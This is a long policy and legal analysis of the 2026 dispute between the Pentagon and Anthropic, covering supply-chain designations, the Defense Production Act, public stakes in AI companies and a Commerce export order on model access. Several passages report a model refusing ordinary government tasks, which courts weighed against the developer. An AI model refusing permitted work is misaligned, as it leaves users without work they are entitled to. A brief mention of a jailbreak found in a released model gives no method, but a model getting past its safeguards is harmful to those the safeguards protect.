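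A developer can also openly affect what soldiers can do by training a model to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the general commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The judges in the second lawsuit gave such refusals much more weight than Lin did. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they counted Claude's refusals of government tasks against Anthropic, even though the company had since resolved the issues. They also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

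Anthropic can shape a model before delivery but has no control over it afterwards. Every developer has the same power to shape its models before delivery. The Pentagon can catch a refusal in testing far more easily than a hidden trap, because it knows which tasks it wants done and can try them.

### Why the Pentagon objects to a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's first argument is that officials who answer to voters and the law should decide what the military does. Amodei agreed in his statement of 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

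A vendor that forbids a lawful use takes over part of the decision about how its model is used, to an extent that depends on the buyer's alternatives. If four companies sell equally good models and one of them excludes autonomous weapons, the Pentagon loses very little by buying from the other three. When one company's model is the only one on the classified networks, as Claude was in February 2026, that company's exclusions start to look like a veto. The Pentagon's real problem was its dependence on one supplier, which it was already solving by signing up others.

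A third premise concerns uncertainty in an emergency, and I would not be the only reader—

or the first—to find it the strongest part of the case. Michael said at an event in February that forces might get used to a model and then, when they needed it urgently, be unable to use it. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Commanders plan around their tools, and a phrase like "mass surveillance" leaves room to argue about whether a particular task falls under it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same point for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. In Thayer's view a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves the department unsure of what it has bought.

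Together these premises support the conclusion that the Pentagon may refuse to buy on Anthropic's terms. Lin and Anthropic both agreed with that. The premises don't justify a ban at the federal housing regulator or a rule about whom a boot maker may buy software from. The narrower ban on Claude in contractors' military work is harder to judge, because a subcontractor could build the model into a weapons system without the Pentagon choosing it. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that the department never explained why those rules would be inadequate.

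### Why Anthropic wanted the two exclusions

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. For weapons, the reason was reliability. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and a person familiar with the company's position told CBS News that Claude might cause unintended escalation or a failed mission if no human checked its targeting. Better models could make this claim false, so it supports an exclusion that the two sides review as the models improve rather than a permanent one.

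The reason for the surveillance exclusion is a gap in the law. Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records, purchase histories and public posts for millions of Americans. Its analysts can read only a few files a day, so most people's records go unread. A model could read every file and write a profile of each person. Each step might be legal because legislators never had to consider anyone doing it on that scale. "All lawful uses" would then include what most people would call mass surveillance.

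The Pentagon replied that it had no such plans. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But if every use under the exclusions is illegal or unwanted, the exclusions barely restrict the Pentagon, and if some are lawful and wanted, Anthropic had reason to worry. The Pentagon's best answer is that the exclusions create disputes over borderline uses. That complaint is fair, and more careful drafting would address much of it.

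Anthropic's weakest premise is that a company should be the one to fill the gap. Its exclusions bind only its own customers, and another developer can undo their effect by selling without them. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should be setting these rules, and that a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive should not be haggling over them. I think that is right as far as it goes—

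but Congress had set no such rules, and a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose is not legislating for anybody else.

### The hypersonic missile question

In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons.

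The two sides give conflicting accounts of Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources on the company's side said it had offered an exception for missile defence. Its spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said that every draft Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael repeated his version in a declaration to the court, saying that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call in real time for an exception.

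Both accounts may be honest if Amodei answered loosely in a meeting and the contract drafts were more careful. The drafts matter more because only a contract would have been binding. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could automate missile defence. The hypothetical therefore no longer described Anthropic's position when the sanctions came, whatever Amodei had said in December.

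If Michael's version were the actual contract term, the Pentagon would win the argument outright, since nobody can wait for a supplier to answer the phone when missiles are minutes away. An exception written in advance solves that problem for missiles but not for an emergency nobody anticipated, which is what the official meant about leading operations by exception. Even in such an emergency, an officer could use the model on the Pentagon's own servers and leave the lawyers to argue about the breach afterwards. Only a refusal by the model would prevent this, so gaps in testing are a greater risk to commanders than the wording of the exclusions.

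### Two statutes, two courts

The two letters of 4 March led to separate lawsuits. Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in Lin's court in San Francisco, together with the President's and Hegseth's bans. It challenged the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) identifies the law behind that second designation as the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), gives the section as 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

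| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
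| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds. On free speech, she found that the company's public stand was a substantial reason for the bans. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the exclusions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted the company clearances and praised it, and that nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

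She held that due process required the government to give an American company notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk and barring it from federal work, unless there was real urgency. She found no such urgency in this case. Earlier notice would also have let Anthropic quickly correct the mistake about remote access.

Lin's third ground was that the government had not complied with the statute. The statute covers covert attacks by an adversary, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, as the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of the company's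 claims, that the President had violated the separation of powers.

The judges in Washington had signalled a different view in April, when they declined to suspend the second designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

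The majority's reading of the definition depends on the word "manipulate". As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" shape the meaning of the whole definition, so a supplier must intend harm to fall under it. But Katsas held that the 2018 Act concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, not why, so Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the department could reasonably fear a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also held that prompt notice after the exclusion was enough.

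The difference in wording explains why the two courts could disagree about the designations, but not why they disagreed about motive, since both were looking at the same dispute. Lin had more evidence of retaliation because she was also judging the two social media posts and a boycott with no legal basis. Michael's memo offers some support for each court's view, since it lists the contract terms first among the reasons for concern and the hostile publicity later. The timing favours Lin's view, though, because the Pentagon had long tolerated the exclusions and kept negotiating over them after it had declared the company a threat.

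Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent she wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She did not believe Congress had intended this, because in her view it passed the Act to protect government systems from dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not such a danger.

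Her objection is strong because the majority defines "manipulate" so broadly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as reading the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software company arranges how its product works, and every product has things it will not do. Only the department's own view of which functions it needs keeps the definition from covering all of them, and that is a weak limit on the department. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still drop any supplier it distrusted through ordinary procurement. It would lose only the quicker route and the label.

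### The request for a rehearing

Under the two rulings, a contractor such as a missile maker can use Claude in its civilian business but not in its Pentagon work. Lin's judgment cancelled Hegseth's boycott and the orders that nine agencies had issued, but the second designation stands. Even before the September ruling, the National Law Review (2026) described contracting offices sending companies certification requests whose wording and scope varied.

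On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argues that the majority stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that Hegseth skipped the notice the law requires. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, filed a brief in support. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no developer can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos.

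The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to Foretek (2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the petitions the court denied. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote, and until it does, the Pentagon may treat a supplier's openly stated limits as a supply-chain risk.

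## Compelled supply and public ownership

Three days before the Pentagon moved to shut Anthropic out, Pete Hegseth threatened the company with an order forcing it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. People often use "nationalisation" for both orders like that and government shareholdings, but ordering a company to supply its product and owning part of the company are separate powers. Kalash extends the word even to procurement and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, but a definition that broad would also cover most defence contractors.

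### Who gets what under each arrangement

In a compelled sale, the state orders a company to sell it a product, and the owners keep the company and the payment. A minority stake makes the state one shareholder among many. If its shares carry no votes, it has only a claim on the profits. A "golden share" lets the state veto decisions listed in advance, such as closing a plant. Under full public ownership, the state holds all the shares and appoints the management.

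| Control over | Compelled sale | Minority stake, no votes | Share with a veto | Full public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | No | Only listed decisions | The developer's own, but not rented chips |
| Weights | A copy, if the order covers one | No | No | Yes |
| Access | The state's own | No | Only listed decisions | Yes |
| Permitted uses | The state's own, if the order overrides the contract | No | Only listed decisions | Yes |
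| Release | No | No | Only listed decisions | Yes |
| Ownership and profit | No | A share of the profit | Blocks listed decisions, often with no profit | Yes |

A golden share with a veto over new models would give a government more influence over their release than a 20 percent non-voting stake. But the government couldn't use the veto to make a developer build a model or hand one over.

### The Defense Production Act

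Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could turn industry towards military needs. The original law had seven titles, one of which let the government requisition private property. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says Congress let this title lapse in 1953, along with the powers over prices and wages, labour disputes and credit. Titles I, III and VII remain.

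Title I lets the President require a company to perform a defence contract ahead of its other work. For a model served over the internet, that would mean serving the Pentagon before other customers. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. Title I also lets the President make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls these broader powers largely untested. The US government used them to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

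Before using this power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. It would have been hard to make these findings for Claude, because the Pentagon was already signing up other suppliers.

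Title III of the Defense Production Act provides for loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Trump invoked it in October 2026 for oil production and refining, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that the administration has acquired direct stakes in more than a dozen companies through the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories) and loan conversions. A developer that wanted public money for a data centre might have to give up shares in return, but Title III gives the government no way to take shares from a developer that doesn't want its money. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act for the 2027 fiscal year, more than twice what Congress had provided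 since 2020.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains definitions, rules for voluntary agreements with industry and a power to demand information. President Biden used the power to demand information in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Republicans called this overreach, and President Trump has since rescinded the order.

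Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Hindustan Times' *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran* reports that in early December negotiators were working on another stopgap, which would run into late March. It could also extend the Act, as the last one did.

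A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and narrow Title I. The President could use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill cleared its committee 41 to 0 in April, two months after Hegseth's threat. The new limits might restrain a President less than they seem to, because the President declares national emergencies.

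### An existing model or a retrained one

Hegseth's threat could have meant ordering Anthropic to supply the same Claude without the contract's exclusions for surveillance and autonomous weapons, or to retrain Claude not to refuse and supply the new version.

For the first order, the government would argue that the product stays the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic would answer that its usage rules are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The regulations under the Act let a company turn away a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power tilts this question towards the government, though neither side is certain to win. The government's position is stronger because the Pentagon's copy of Claude was fixed, so removing two clauses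 from the contract would not have changed the model's weights.

Retraining is much harder to justify. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and author of CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily produce. Baker objects, in a passage Rozenshtein quotes, that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly and did not. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes, and used that reasoning against Trump's emergency tariffs. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

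The line between an existing product and a new one is harder to draw for a model than for a tank. Anthropic already has a "helpful only" test version of Mythos Preview, so an unrestricted model can exist before anyone orders it. The company also sells Claude Gov, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as fine-tuned for national security with fewer restrictions than the civilian model. The government could cite Claude Gov to argue that Anthropic already adjusts refusals as a service. Anthropic could reply that it has never supplied the test version to a customer, and that the regulation depends on what a company supplies, not what it keeps for internal use. The government's argument looks stronger for a modest adjustment, and Anthropic's for a model with no safeguards.

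The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, whereas the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders. The Pentagon would also face an unsettled free-speech objection. If training a model involves editorial choices, forcing Anthropic to train refusals out of its model could amount to making the company express values it rejects.

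Under current law, the Pentagon could very probably get priority access to Claude and might well get it without the two exclusions, but it would probably lose in court if it ordered retraining. An expert quoted by Courthouse News said that forcing Anthropic to drop the exclusions or retrain Claude would be unprecedented, because the government has never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considers unsafe. Refusing an order carries criminal penalties, so Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and asked a court for an emergency halt.

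### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth threatened to commandeer Claude and, on the same day, to designate its maker a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argued that Claude could not be both a danger to the Pentagon and essential to it, and that the threats were a negotiating tactic. Judge Lin also found it inconsistent to call the company both essential and a threat.

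The government later feared hidden behaviour in a future version of Anthropic's model, and a department with that fear should not order the same company to build one. Retraining also depends on the staff's skill and goodwill, and an inspector would find it harder to tell whether researchers had done their best than to count tonnes of steel. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that armies often depend on suppliers they distrust, and that a department might compel deliveries for six months while it finds a replacement. That would make sense if the department feared instead that Anthropic might withdraw.

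Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped its threat to compel supply in favour of the designation. Such a threat can work even if it is never carried out, because a company that cannot predict how a court would rule may settle. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), accused the administration of using the Act to "extort American companies" and warned that this would destroy its bipartisan support.

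### Seizure and compensation

A President who found the Act too narrow might claim power as commander in chief to seize a developer. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when he ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It found that neither the Constitution nor any statute that Truman relied on gave him the power, and noted that Congress had considered and rejected using seizure to settle labour disputes.

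Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since become the standard test. Under it, a President's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. The wording of Title I is therefore decisive for AI. If the Act covers an order to retrain a model, the President's power is at its strongest. If it doesn't, he has to explain why he holds a power that Congress withheld, and the lapse of the requisition title in 1953 would count against him.

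*Youngstown* doesn't stop Congress from nationalising a developer by law. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would then require the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means market value. OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion is 28 times the Pentagon's whole request under the Defense Production Act for 2027. Taking only the weights might cost less, but the government would probably still have to pay, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the clause. A court would have trouble setting the price because the company would still have its own copy, and its loss would depend on how the government used the second copy and how well it guarded that copy.

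### Intel, OpenAI and the 50% bill

For decades, the US government avoided owning parts of healthy companies. Its large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG during the financial crisis of the late 2000s were rescues, and it later sold the shares. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, which made it the company's largest shareholder. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) puts the figure at $11.1 billion, which includes grants Intel had already received.

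SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* compares the Intel purchase with two other deals. The Pentagon put $400 million into the rare-earth miner MP Materials for an effective 15% stake. In U.S. Steel, the government took no ordinary equity but received a golden share that lets it veto plant closures and other major decisions. The Intel deal also has a safeguard, which lets the government buy another 5% if the company gives up majority control of its chip factories.

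OpenAI's proposal came from the company itself. Altman suggested giving the government 5%, and wanted every large American developer to put the same share into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. At the reported valuation, OpenAI's part would be worth

$$0.05 \times 852 = 42.6 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, the stake would provide a one-time payment of about $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each person would get about $5 a year. Non-voting shares would give the government no say over which models OpenAI releases or how customers use them. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, the other owners could still outvote a 5% holder.

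Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. It would take half of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chip makers, and pay every American an annual sum, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). Before Sanders introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the shares would carry votes and that the government would get equal representation on each board. With exactly half the votes, the government and the other owners could block each other, so the plan would work more like a broad veto than full ownership.

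A company that transfers a fraction $s$ of itself by issuing new shares must issue $s/(1-s)$ times its existing number. Altman's proposal would therefore increase the number of shares by about 5.3%, and Sanders's would double it. Under Sanders's proposal, existing owners would lose half their claim without payment, which raises the Takings Clause again. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for a scheme that took up to 47% of their crop in a year. Supporters of a share transfer would call it a tax, since taxes are not normally takings. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) discusses a version by the scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz in which companies pay in their existing classes of shares, in exact proportion. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a tax that only a few companies owe and must pay in shares.

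Trump was receptive to public stakes in AI companies but gave few details. In June 2026 he told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, and promised to look into it. He has also named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies in which the government might take stakes, according to CoinGape. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children, while the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. By November, according to Wu, Washington had decided it wanted to own a piece of AI, but politicians had not agreed on why.

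### What a public stake could achieve

Wu distinguishes redistributing AI's gains from strengthening public oversight, two aims that the proposals tend to conflate. A non-voting stake serves only redistribution, while a golden share mostly serves oversight.

The argument for sharing the gains is that AI may make a few companies enormously valuable while other people lose work to it. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Kalash adds that companies would benefit too, because people who share in the profits have more reason to tolerate the companies. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) replies that the state can share private wealth through taxes without owning anything. The federal government already takes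 21% of corporate profits. A 5% stake is a claim on what remains, or $0.05 \times 0.79 \approx 4\%$ of pre-tax profit, so raising the tax rate by four points would bring in about as much. One advantage of shares over a profit tax is that they can gain value for years before a company earns a taxable profit, though they can also lose value.

Sanders's board seats would give elected officials a direct part in decisions that a handful of executives now make. Schneier on Security expects the companies to influence the government instead, citing Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. By its account, the fund has not made those companies greener, and Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. The comparison fits a passive fund best, since a government with half the votes could block a plan that a small investor could only object to. But a government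 with that stake would also have more to lose. Under the same 4% payout, half of OpenAI would bring each American about $50 a year instead of $5, and voters may come to resent a safety rule that reduces the payment.

A public owner might also protect a developer better, by refusing a foreign buyer or paying for counter-espionage measures that private shareholders think too expensive. The Intel safeguard gives a stake a security purpose, but it works through a contract term that the government could have attached to a grant. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Policy Alternatives* (2026) argues that Washington can meet its defence objectives without buying shares. That seems right for guarding weights, where a subsidy or a legal duty would be enough. It is less clear for a developer close to bankruptcy, because buying the company may be the quickest way to keep the weights and the staff together.

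Opponents fear that public ownership would concentrate power. The government already regulates the developers and buys from them, and ownership would give it a third way to influence them. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticises the Intel stake from the left, as part of an opaque wealth fund that favours corporate interests and that the executive is assembling piece by piece without legislation. Avi-Yonah answers that Congress should enact any transfer of shares, which would make it more transparent and bring it under conflict-of-interest rules. A statute would remove much of the secrecy, but a later administration could still use its votes to influence a model's answers to the public unless the law also took those votes away.

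A government that holds a passive stake in an AI firm, without votes or board seats, has no means of slowing the firm's work. Under full ownership, slower work is a serious risk because the researchers could resign. The United States has a partial remedy at nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, which the government owns but contractors run, so the scientists are not civil servants. But these laboratories have never had to serve a product to millions of people and improve it every few months.

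### When the regulator owns shares

Thubron reports that critics worry the government would become both shareholder and regulator. If a safety rule delayed a new model and cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85.2 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $4.3 billion on paper, and one with a 50% stake would lose $42.6 billion. Officials would then have a financial reason to weaken the rule, even if they thought it was right.

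The government already has an interest in AI companies' profits through the corporate tax, and it regulates them anyway. But the tax applies to every company, so it doesn't give officials a reason to prefer one developer to another the way a stake in a single developer does. In June 2026 Lutnick was handling the export controls on Anthropic's models while also favouring a fund to hold shares in AI companies. The government owned no part of OpenAI at the time. If it had, Anthropic and its customers could reasonably have wondered whether the controls were meant to protect the country or the fund's investment.

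Altman's proposal that every large developer contribute the same 5% would remove much of this bias if they all joined. There would still be a bias towards the contributors as a group over start-ups and the free open-weight models that undercut them. An independent fund without voting rights would keep officials from directing the companies, but the Treasury would still gain when the shares rose.

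Congress has begun with narrower rules. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defence panel wants limits on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, an oversight board and regular briefings. Those provisions concern the Pentagon, but the government acquired its Intel stake through the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls.

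## When access to a model counts as an export: the US order of June 2026

Congress wrote the US export laws mainly for goods and know-how that pass from one person to another. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used these laws to stop foreigners from using two AI models whose weights stayed with the company that made them. The department had never used the laws this way before, and whether it may do so again depends on what a few words in them mean.

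### Exports, releases and deemed exports

The main US law on exporting dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations that cover physical goods, software and "technology". The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as a drawing of a turbine blade.

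An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, whoever receives it. An American who emails a turbine drawing to an American colleague in Paris has exported it to France. A release means revealing technology or source code to a foreign person by showing it, describing it or writing it down. If that person is in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to their home country, called a deemed export. Letting a Canadian engineer in California read controlled source code is an export to Canada. Green card holders don't count as foreign persons under the regulations.

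The code that trains a model fits these rules easily, because it is source code like any other. Weights also fit fairly well, because they are a file. Sending them abroad is a transmission, which requires a licence if the regulations control that file. The regulations do not cover published software and technology, so anyone may download an open-weight model.

API access is much harder to fit into the definition of an export, because the source code and weights stay where they are. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, without possession of the technology behind it.

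### The rule that controlled weights

No export rule named model weights until January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule is best known for its limits on chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would deny applications by default for destinations outside a short list of allies, according to the National Law Review. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad, if the data centre used American chips.

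In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it left the text in place. A year later the GAO, the audit office of Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule too, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. So the unenforced control on weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the United States was about to enforce a control on access that it hadn't written down. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026 in a regulation mostly about chips, so weights no longer have their own classification.

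Even if 4E091 had been fully in force, it would not have led to the June order, because it restricted who could receive a model's weights and Anthropic was not sending the weights to anyone.

### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. Reddie describes a frenzied few days inside the administration.

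The result was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The stated fear, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), was that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but Lutnick gave no facts to support it.

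Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because BIS informs one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't restrict. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters more often lately. One in April 2025 stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the public learned of the letter only because the company had to tell its investors. BIS reversed its position that July, again without publishing anything. The Nvidia letter, though, concerned shipping chips to one country, which nobody doubted was an export.

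Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, saying it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. Its older models stayed available. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. It knows even less about the people using a business account, where one company's software may pass on questions from thousands of employees.

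Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and had confirmed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that Congress sets out in law and that is based on technical facts.

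### How the order ended

A group of cybersecurity leaders wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the order. On 18 June, members of the House asked Commerce what legal authority it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), and on 23 June a customer sued.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their American staff had never formally needed permission. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases.

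This exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for four days a foreign engineer at a listed organisation could use Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, but not Fable 5, which had them. This makes some sense if the government was worried about who the users were, since it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. A worry about a hole in Fable's safeguards explains the exemption less well, because Mythos 5 had no such safeguards to get round.

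The remaining controls ended on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that the controls in the first letter, including those on deemed exports, "are withdrawn" for both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, with additional safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

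In July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, though the export order no longer required this. Anthropic had restricted the model to approved organisations since its launch, and had now also promised to consult the government about releases.

### Two provisions and what they need

The first letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the 2018 Act lets Commerce put interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

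Both provisions apply only if a model is an item that the regulations cover and a foreigner's use of it is an export. If either premise is false, the order had no legal basis. The diversion risk matters only for section 744.22, so the government could lose the argument about China and Russia and still win under section 4817.

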